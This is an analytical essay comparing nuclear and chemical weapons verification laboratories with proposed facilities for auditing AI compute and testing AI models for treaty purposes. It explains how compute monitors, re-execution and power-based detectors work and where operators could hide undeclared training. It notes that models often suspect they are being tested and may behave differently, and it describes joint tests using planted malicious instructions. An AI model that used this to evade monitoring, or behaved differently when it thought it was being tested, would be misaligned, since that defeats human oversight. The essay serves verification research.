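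The origin of the remaining particles was still in dispute. The Arms Control Association reported that the agency had traced most of the highly enriched particles to parts from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official, but could not reach a definite conclusion about the others. In November the IAEA (2005) was still analysing where they came from. The finding did not excuse Iran for hiding the workshop, and its government had been untruthful about the tests, though largely truthful about the particles.

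### Particles at undeclared places

The second Iranian dispute had the opposite outcome. In 2019 the IAEA had questions about four places that Iran had never declared. Iran had cleared and levelled the ground at one of them, Lavisan-Shian, in 2003 and 2004, and the agency decided a visit would be pointless. Inspectors visited the other three, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made particles at each, which contributed to the Board's vote of June 2025.

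The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that agency staff believe Varamin was a small secret plant for milling and converting uranium between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, yet swipes taken there in August 2020 still showed particles consistent with conversion. Turquzabad was apparently a store for containers, some of which came from Varamin. The particles found at Turquzabad were more varied, including natural, slightly depleted and low enriched uranium, and the work at Varamin could not account for all of them.

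Iran's explanations changed over time. In June 2023 it told the agency that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the origin of the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, and that no nuclear activity had taken place at either site. For Marivan it offered a possible explanation of the depleted uranium. The agency then no longer considered that question outstanding, but it did not withdraw its view that Iran had carried out explosive tests there as part of undeclared nuclear work.

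By June 2025 Iran's main explanation was sabotage. Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA wrote in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that security officials had found clues that somebody had deliberately contaminated the sites. The mission described Turquzabad as an industrial area with warehouses for detergents, food and tyres, and Varamin as a former sodium sulphate works. It also complained that the agency had relied on forged documents and photographs from Israel, and that nobody had given Iran the data behind a claimed match between particles at Turquzabad and at a Tehran laboratory.

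None of this contradicts the laboratories' findings, since Iran's sabotage argument assumes that the particles were there. The disagreement was over what the agency concluded about the sites. Grossi said that same month, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, that the three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency based that conclusion on the particles together with satellite images, documents and Iran's own answers, and Iran attacked the parts of this evidence that did not come from a laboratory.

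Iran's objection to Israeli intelligence has some force. Even if the laboratories are neutral, the choice of where to swipe depends on tips, most of which come from states with large intelligence services. But a false tip should lead to clean swipes. If Iran is innocent, saboteurs must have brought several kinds of uranium to the sites, and Iranian officials must then have happened to scrape the ground at Turquzabad just before the inspectors arrived. No particle measurement can rule that out, but it is hard to believe.

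### Salisbury and the laboratory in Spiez

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and said the poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. It asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. A team from the OPCW's secretariat collected its own samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them. On 12 April the secretariat sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all other member states.

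Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had received confidential information from the laboratory at Spiez, in Switzerland. He said the analysis had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, and a precursor used to make it. PBS reported that he also said NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it, which, if true, would point away from Moscow.

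The Swiss laboratory at Spiez could not defend itself. The OPCW had refused a Russian request to name the laboratories, and the Spiez spokesman, Andreas Bucher, told Russian media that the laboratory's contract bound it to confidentiality. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny anything.

The secretariat answered on 18 April. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü explained that the precursor, known as 3Q, was in the control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had put it there as a quality check. Two of the designated laboratories had reported finding it, and the secretariat had recorded this in its report. The nerve agent was the only chemical the laboratories had found in the Salisbury samples.

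Üzümcü's account fits the OPCW's practice of sending each laboratory an unmarked control alongside the real sample. Anyone who read a laboratory's report without knowing which container was the control could easily mistake a chemical planted in the control for evidence from the crime scene. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russia made that mistake or knew the chemical came from the control.

After the meeting, Viktor Kholstov, who heads a Russian government centre on the chemical and biological weapons conventions, said Russia did not accept the explanation (Interfax, *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent*). Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said the secretariat's statement did not match Russia's own analysis of the OPCW report (The Moscow Times, 2018).

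Russia's ambassador made a better argument at the same meeting. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2018) pointed out that the report neither used the word "Novichok" nor mentioned a Russian origin. Both points were compatible with the OPCW's finding, because Britain had asked the secretariat to identify the chemical, not its maker. Britain's case against Russia needed further evidence of who had made the agent and who had brought it to Salisbury. Shulgin argued that several countries had worked on such agents, including Britain at its defence laboratory in Porton Down.

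Shulgin also demanded the spectra, the instrument readings from which chemists identify a compound, and complained that the secretariat had passed them only to London. Üzümcü told the same meeting that the secretariat never shares the laboratories' full reports with member states, because that could reveal which laboratories had done the work. His statement is hard to reconcile with Shulgin's complaint. Shulgin's request was reasonable in itself, since a chemist needs the data to check an identification.

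Spiez kept to the confidentiality rule, and the laboratories found what the secretariat had planted in the control sample. But the secrecy that protected the laboratories from pressure also left Lavrov's claim without an official answer for four days and prevented Russian chemists from checking the result. A secretariat might reduce these problems by publishing the spectra without the laboratory's name, although experts could perhaps identify the laboratory from its instrument or style of reporting.

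### What the finding decides

In all three disputes, the accused government contested what the central measurement showed about who was responsible, but not the measurement itself. Iran accepted that the particles existed and, in 2005, relied on them. Russia disputed where 3Q had come from and withheld judgement on the rest until it saw the data, but it did not offer a competing analysis of the Salisbury samples.

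Even a finding based on excellent laboratory work can lead to very little. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA cannot punish anybody, and that both it and the OPCW depend largely on member states and the UN Security Council for enforcement. After Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

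### Samples that nobody could take

A laboratory also cannot analyse a sample that inspectors were not allowed to take. Iran is the clearest recent example. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. That day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, later joined by the United States, and the inspection never took place. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

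Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported on 19 November that Grossi had told the Board the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can now verify the location of the more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had before the strikes.

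The agency has lost chances both to collect swipes and to verify declared stocks of uranium. Traces on a surface can survive for a long time, as the Varamin particles did for some 17 years after the plant had closed, but a container of enriched uranium can be removed in an afternoon. The agency therefore sets targets for how often inspectors must verify declared stocks. The IAEA (2025) warned in November 2025 that the longer it cannot do so, the weaker its ability to give assurances becomes. By June 2026 it could draw no conclusion about a large part of the material that Iran had declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a Board resolution, called for full access. Twenty-one governors voted for it, three against and ten abstained.

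According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring and says that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to inspectors' return. Both sides can be right, since the bombing interrupted the inspections and Iran has kept them from resuming, but the cause makes no difference to the laboratories.

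Even the particle findings of 2019 and 2020 depended on access that inspectors no longer have. Iran was then provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights to visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. It stopped in February 2021. In September 2023 it also withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement permits. Grossi objected that this seriously affected inspections, particularly at the enrichment plants. Iran answered that it had a sovereign right to refuse inspectors and would consider new names.

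### Who has a laboratory

The networks are also open to the complaint that most of the world has no part in them. Five of the sixteen laboratories on the test ban treaty's list are in Europe outside Russia. Africa and the Middle East have one each, and South Asia, South-East Asia and the Arab states have none. If the Egyptian or Indonesian government receives a finding from the network, it has to trust laboratories in other countries, several of them in nuclear-armed states.

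Funding adds to the imbalance, because rich states paid most of the cost of the IAEA's new laboratories and support most of the network laboratories. Even if nobody falsifies results, the donors can decide which methods receive funding and which countries gain expertise, and their intelligence services help decide where inspectors look.

The organisations can reply that new laboratories can already join, at least at the OPCW, which helps newcomers and has designated laboratories in India, Pakistan and Iran. Reserving places for each region would be fairer in principle, but a weak laboratory could produce a false accusation as easily as a biased laboratory could. The Iranian finding of 2005 also suggests that funding does not determine results, because it disappointed one of the network's main backers.

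These replies answer the charge of bias better than the charge of exclusion. The OPCW says that designation takes specialised infrastructure and long-term investment. Many governments cannot afford this or would rather spend the money on hospitals. A state without a laboratory is also at a disadvantage when it is accused, because to check the OPCW's result it would have to find a foreign laboratory willing to analyse its portion of the sample.

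## What a facility for auditing computing would do

A secretariat that checked an AI agreement would have to rely on records and measurements from data centres, because training a model leaves no dust for inspectors to collect. Which records and measurements it needed would depend on what the agreement limited.

### What an agreement might limit

States could cap the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the long computation that sets a model's weights. They could also cap the number of AI chips a state or company owns, or forbid further training of a model while its risks are too great. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines many such rules, but only for computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on ordinary computers, and small violations could look like measurement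 error.

Proposals for auditing computing build verification around chips because chips are easier to account for than AI's other inputs. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses, while the chips are specialised and fill large buildings.

A cap on chip ownership would be the simplest to check. Inspectors would need to know who owns how many chips and whether anyone is hiding more, but not what the chips compute. For a cap on training runs, inspectors would also have to confirm that the computing took place as declared and that the same chips did no other large job. Either cap would become less restrictive over time, as chips get faster and algorithms need fewer operations. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while states prepare defences, and doubt that it could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely.

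Harack, Trager and colleagues compare five kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, and could verify the sharing of chips if the sender accepted the risk of misuse. They do not think states can yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but expect five years of serious effort to change this. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

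### What evidence a data centre holds

Data centres already produce some of the raw evidence. Operators log computing jobs, and during training they regularly save the model's state so they can resume after a crash. Collecting other evidence would require new equipment.

| Evidence | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Declared job records | Which code, data and chips the operator says it used | Operators hold the information, but no treaty format exists |
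| Saved training states | Whether the declared code and data lead from one state to the next | Researchers have tried re-execution, with few experiments on training |
| Network traffic | What entered and left the data centre, or what the chips sent each other | Designs and simulations |
| Power readings | Whether the chips did work that the operator did not declare | Trials on individual chips |
| The chips | How many there are, where they are and whether anyone has altered them | Counting needs little new technology, but tracing chips already sold would be hard |

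The chips could also provide evidence of their own use. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on data that neither party can read and signs the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that present versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technology, and manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

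Separate devices are easier to secure, because engineers can fit them to existing chips and design them mainly for security. A network tap, for instance, copies the data passing through a cable. Tapping the links between chips would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, so taps on the slower links between servers are more realistic. Those slower links can still carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap has to sample the traffic or reduce it to something much smaller. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

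Whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews could supply evidence sooner, since they need little new equipment. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### From declaration to report

A compute audit would begin with a declaration. The operator lists each large job with its code, data, settings, chips and saved states.

The operator then has to seal this record before it knows which parts anyone will check. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The secretariat can therefore hold the hashes of thousands of files without seeing their contents, and later confirm that a file is the one the operator sealed.

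Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and hash whatever passed through, independently of the operator. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of everything the secretariat received, so the operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The operator would have to keep the underlying data for as long as the agreement required. The individual parts exist, but nobody has yet tested the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

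The next step is to choose segments at random, such as the stretch of training between two saved states or a batch of answers that the model gave to users. If the secretariat chose alone, an operator might suspect it of picking the most secret parts. The gateway design includes a joint coin flip for another purpose. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them. The same method could choose the segments without letting either side steer the result.

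Staff then run each chosen segment again on equipment that both sides trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that compares the stored files with their hashes and then re-runs small blocks of the computation in protected hardware. The hash check comes first because a perfect re-run of an altered file would prove nothing.

Finally, staff compare the new result with the recorded one and report whether the difference is within an agreed tolerance. A match shows that the declared inputs lead to the declared output. Inspectors need further checks to establish that the operator produced the output that way, such as checking that the starting weights and the order of the training data were random. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which of these checks would be enough.

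There are alternatives to re-execution, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares them by what each requires people to trust. Protected hardware is fast, but everyone must trust its maker. Replaying saved states takes little computing but gives only statistical evidence. Having several parties run the same job works as long as one of them is honest, and a network of facilities would offer something close to this. A cryptographic proof would be ideal because anyone can check it without trusting the hardware, but producing one is very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a modest model. Models produce answers one token, or word fragment, at a time, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days.

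### Why honest results differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip performs vast numbers of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

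These tiny differences can grow, because once a model picks a different word, the rest of its answer may change too. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave one model the same input 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and got 80 different outputs.

An auditor may be able to remove the variation, and match results exactly, by using the same chips, software and grouping of requests as the operator. Google trained its first Gemini models on equipment that gives repeatable results. Baker and colleagues also suggest whole-number arithmetic, because adding whole numbers causes no rounding error. But a secretariat would audit many operators with different equipment, and some would object to changing theirs, so the secretariat would probably still need to tolerate small differences in results.

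Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance by experiment. They ran models on trusted hardware in every configuration they considered acceptable and measured how much honest results differed. When they also fixed the random numbers that a model uses to choose each token, more than 98% of tokens matched. By averaging the remaining differences over 300 tokens, they could detect almost perfectly whether somebody had substituted a version of the model with coarsely rounded weights.

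When the honest results came from two types of Nvidia chip, however, the normal range widened for one of the models, and a small change in its settings became harder to detect. A secretariat that allows more kinds of equipment will therefore have a weaker test.

*TAO* (2025) is more detailed, with a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical limits on rounding error and on measurements across devices. Because no single run of a model is the "true" one, *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses an idealised full-precision calculation as the reference and expects honest runs to differ from it in a stable pattern. The CTBTO's zeta score uses a similar idea.

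Most of this work concerns finished models answering questions. There is less evidence about training, although Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

### How many segments to check

Suppose that 1% of an operator's declared segments are false. The chance that 300 segments chosen at random are all honest is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

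1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The formula is the same as for finding a rare enriched grain on a swipe. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the size of the record. If 10% of segments were false, 30 checks would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the share is 0.1%, the same chance takes 3,200 checks. An operator hiding a large training run would probably have to misreport much more than 1% of its computing, so small violations are the hardest to detect.

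The work of re-running segments depends on how long each one is. A run that used 10,000 chips for 100 days and saved its state every half hour would have 4,800 segments. Re-running 300 of them would use a sixteenth of the original computing and take a verification cluster of 1,000 chips about two months. If the operator saved the state every three minutes, the same 300 checks would take about six days, but the operator would have to store ten times as many saved states.

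Honest segments can also fail. If 1% do, 300 checks of an entirely honest operator would produce about three false alarms. An operator with 1% false segments would have about six failures, three of them real. Six failures are too few to support an accusation, because an honest operator would have six or more about one time in twelve.

A second facility can help, as it does when two laboratories analyse one divided sample. If it re-runs the segments that failed and its errors are independent of the first facility's, only 1% of the three false alarms should fail again, leaving about 0.03 false alarms on average. If each facility recognises 90% of the false segments it checks, the chance of catching at least one falls only from 93% with one facility to 91% when both must agree that a segment is false.

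But the errors may well not be independent. Both facilities might use the same model of chip and the same software, or set their tolerance from the same calibration runs. Some calculations are numerically sensitive on any machine. Both facilities also receive copies of the same files, so a segment will fail twice if a file was damaged before the operator sealed it. If half of the false alarms had a shared cause, about 1.5 would recur in the second check, fifty times as many as if the errors were independent.

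Giving the second facility different chips and software would remove some of these shared causes, but it would also widen the range of honest results. The secretariat could measure how often both facilities err on the same segment by sending them segments it knows to be honest.

### Work that nobody declared

Re-execution can show that the declared jobs are genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, inspectors have to compare the declared work with the total capacity of the data centre. One version of this comparison, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, uses the following formula:

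chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips ran for 100 days, a total of 24 million chip-hours, and the operator declared 4 × 10^25 operations. If the peak is 4 × 10^18 operations an hour and an efficient job reaches 50% of it, the declared work accounts for 20 million chip-hours. The missing 4 million would keep about 1,700 chips busy for the full 100 days. But if an efficient job reaches only 40%, the declared work accounts for 25 million chip-hours and nothing is missing. Real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so whether any chip-hours appear to be missing depends heavily on an estimate that the operator can dispute.

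Power readings could help auditors check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A statistical model learned the normal pattern from recordings of the chip answering requests and standing idle, then flagged anything that looked different. Without having seen any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training among the declared work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

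If 10,000 chips each raised alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. The rate is unreliable because it is estimated from one alarm, but a large data centre would still need a rule for ignoring isolated alarms.

The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out some kinds of declared work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training without raising false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and sometimes run known training to test the monitor, although that reveals only some of the faults. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

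Neither method helps with a data centre the secretariat does not know about. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with cameras and hard-to-copy identity marks. If 1% of registered chips had gone missing, 300 checks would have the same 95% probability of finding at least one missing chip.

Confirming that nobody has altered a chip is much harder. Specialists would have to scan it or strip it layer by layer and compare the circuits with the design, which is practical only for a sample of chips. This is the part of a compute audit that most resembles the treaty laboratories' work, because inspectors can pick and seal chips and could send some from the same batch to laboratories in two countries.

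### Why the work may have to stay on site

Computer records have some advantages over swipes. Staff can copy them exactly, so two facilities can test the same segment without splitting a sample, and they don't degrade in transit. But inspectors take swipes themselves, whereas the operator supplies the job records. This is the main reason for the early hashes, and for wanting a device outside the operator's control to make them.

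A swipe sample is also less sensitive than a job record. A swipe may reveal a plant's history, but a job record can contain the model's weights, the training data and users' private questions, and removing the operator's name would do little to protect them. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

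Most proposals therefore bring the auditors' equipment to the data, or at least to a place that the operator can guard. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the secretariat supplies and secures a small cluster of chips. The operator's side controls the room around the cluster, supervises its use, searches people for storage devices as they leave and blocks radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure. Large amounts of data can go into the cluster, but only a small result, such as a pass or a fail, can come out. The nearest precedent is the IAEA's shared laboratory inside the Rokkasho plant.

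Harack and colleagues also consider a neutral site. It could serve several operators and would be easier for other governments to inspect, but each operator would have to send its secrets off-site. An on-site cluster avoids that, but one would have to be built and guarded at every large data centre.

Finding equipment that both sides trust would also be difficult. Exact re-execution is easiest on the operator's type of chip, but a rival state may have designed or made that chip. Staff could convert the operator's code to run on chips that the secretariat trusts more, and accept a wider tolerance when comparing results. They could also imitate the operator's chip in software, but one specialist told Baker and colleagues that this takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing, so it would suit only tiny samples.

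Auditors are another risk to secrecy. A fixed auditing program reveals the least, but its designers must foresee every question. Human auditors can follow up an odd result, but they remember what they have seen. If AI auditors were reliable enough, they could also follow up, and staff could wipe their memory afterwards.

Users' questions need separate protection. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators store them only briefly, perhaps for days, or let large customers keep their own logs. If the storage period were short, the secretariat would have to choose its segments quickly.

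### Trials under way

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most complete trial so far, although it is the vendor's own account and reports no results yet. Lucid, which makes verification technology, is installing its system in a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters. The first version covers two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each and is meant to check where the computing takes place, whether the jobs match the declared list and which model is loaded.

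The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures too. This separation between tester and tested resembles the OPCW's proficiency tests, but the institute is also Lucid's partner and host, so outsiders will depend on the published results to judge how hard the institute tried.

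In its 18-month project, Lucid aims to estimate computing from power readings to within 10% of H100 benchmarks, and to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any network traffic above the approved level. It must also repair every serious vulnerability that the testers find. A 10% error would be too large for some treaty purposes, because in a data centre with 10,000 chips it is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all the time.

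Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are far fewer than a leading AI cluster uses, that nobody has solved the problem of scaling to 100,000, and that the system cannot detect chips it isn't installed on. The paper does not consider the result fit for a treaty.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for re-execution, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. According to Lucid, Amodo's review of the field found significant progress on the algorithms but rated the security of re-execution servers, the installation of network taps and physical security as not on track. The review also found that adversarial testing of re-execution had not started.

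Researchers broadly agree on what to build. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps and re-execution that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres in rival states. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 participants at a Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a similar outline, with declarations, added devices and a sealed verification cluster.

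The field remains small. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Cankaya's participants thought almost nobody in mainland China was working on verification for a treaty. Equipment that both sides trust will be hard to develop if only one side's engineers have examined it.

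## What a facility for testing models would do

An audit of computing can show that a training run went as its operator declared, but not what the finished model can do. If an agreement banned certain abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, somebody would have to test models for them. Government institutes and private companies already test models for AI developers, and a treaty facility could use many of their methods. But the results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, much more than the result of a uranium measurement does.

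### From a treaty clause to a test

The secretariat would first have to define the treaty's terms precisely enough for a model to be tested against them. A phrase such as "able to break into networks" does not specify how well defended the network is, how long the model may take or how often it must succeed.

Much of the current advice on testing models is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links national AI institutes. The guide advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring before they choose tasks, and to state what they have left out. The tasks have to be suitably difficult, because a test that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between models. Testers also need to consider whether the model saw the answers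 during training, which is less likely if the tasks are unpublished.

NAAIMES considers it best practice for testers to agree on their experiments and draft the results report before they receive the model. A treaty facility would have particular reason to do this. If its staff set the pass mark after seeing the score, the developer's government could accuse them of choosing it to get the result they wanted.

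The guide covers only tests graded by software, and mostly tests of what a model can do when asked. It doesn't explain how to build new tests, get past a model's safeguards or interpret the results, and it leaves most of the detail on agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) to other documents. A treaty facility would need guidance on all of these subjects.

### Drawing out what a model can do

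Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, give it tools such as a programming environment, or train it briefly on worked examples. They also decide whether to turn off the developer's safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful help. Safeguards may make a model refuse a task it could have done, so a test of ability usually needs them off.

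Testers can also inflate a model's score on certain tasks by adjusting the instructions until it does well on them. NAAIMES therefore recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the method, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Testers should not look at the last set until they have finished adjusting. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small tests. A test with 40 tasks would leave about ten for the final score, and a score near 50% on ten tasks has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

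The uranium on a swipe sample has a true isotope ratio, so laboratories' measurements of it get closer together as their instruments improve. A capability test, however, shows only what the testers got the model to do. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

More attempts solve only part of this problem. Just as 300 checks would probably expose an operator with 1% false segments, 300 failed attempts with one method are good evidence that it works less than 1% of the time, but they are no evidence about methods that nobody tried.

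A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the model broke into the test network, it has the ability, and a second facility can check the record and repeat the attempt. If two laboratories report clearly different isotope ratios for the same grain, at least one of them is wrong, but two facilities that report different scores for a model may both be right. The higher score is usually the better estimate of what the model can do, because the facility with the lower score probably tried less hard to bring out the ability. A secretariat should therefore not average the scores, since the average would usually underestimate the model.

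Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. In a UK government test, a pre-release Claude model considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

A treaty could set a minimum effort for testing a model, in staff hours, computing and methods, and treat a negative result as "not found with this effort". The nearest equivalent in the nuclear laboratories is probably the detection limit. The Korean institute in the IAEA's network had to show that it could detect a nanogram of uranium, so when it found none, the agency knew how much the institute might have missed. A minimum effort would also make facilities easier to compare. But the required methods would go out of date as people found better ones, and the secretariat would need the power to revise them without a new round of negotiations.

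### What happened when several institutes ran the same test

National institutes have run joint exercises since 2024 to find out how much their results differ. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model. They used tests that leading models had already largely mastered, because they wanted to compare their procedures rather than learn anything new about the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

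| Team | School mathematics, correct answers | Reading comprehension, F1 score | Instructions for reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The F1 score combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.

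On mathematics, Singapore's first result was 89.9%, more than six points below the American one, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and read each other's logs, the full records of what the model received and wrote. They found differences in how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much the teams let the model write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

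If the margins in the table are standard uncertainties, the CTBTO's zeta score for the British and American results is about 2 on mathematics, which is borderline, and about 19 on reading comprehension, far beyond the CTBTO's limit of 3. Yet neither team had made a mistake; the American team had spent more time refining its instructions. The stated margins presumably cover chance variation between runs, and they don't include the effect of the testers' effort, which was many times larger.

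In the second exercise, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, in which teams from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

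To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore's team gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were malicious requests, which a model could pass only by refusing. Others were harmless requests that led the model to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The two models passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The team ran the tests only once in each language, and a pass rate near 50% on 156 tasks has a standard error of four percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

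Human graders and two other AI models marked all the results. The AI graders disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. The human graders recognised the request as malicious, but the AI graders classed it as harmless. A facility that relied on AI graders alone could easily get a borderline case wrong.

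A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that in Farsi the models often started a harmful task but could not finish it because they failed to operate the translated tools. One model seemed harder to trick into leaking information in Farsi than in English, by eight points. The team attributed this to a lack of skill and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved.

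To test hacking ability, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on two sets of practice tasks, one with 79 tasks and one with 40. They ran each task ten times and then changed one setting at a time. Some settings hardly mattered. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. But when the testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the larger set fell by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive. The list of lessons at the end of the report mistakenly swaps the two models, an error that a reader would need the logs to correct.

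The scoring rule also affected the results. In the larger set, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and Model E did so for 49%. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score on that task is 20%, but its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. For a ban on a dangerous ability, the second figure is usually more relevant, because an attacker can keep trying.

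### Failures and successes that aren't real

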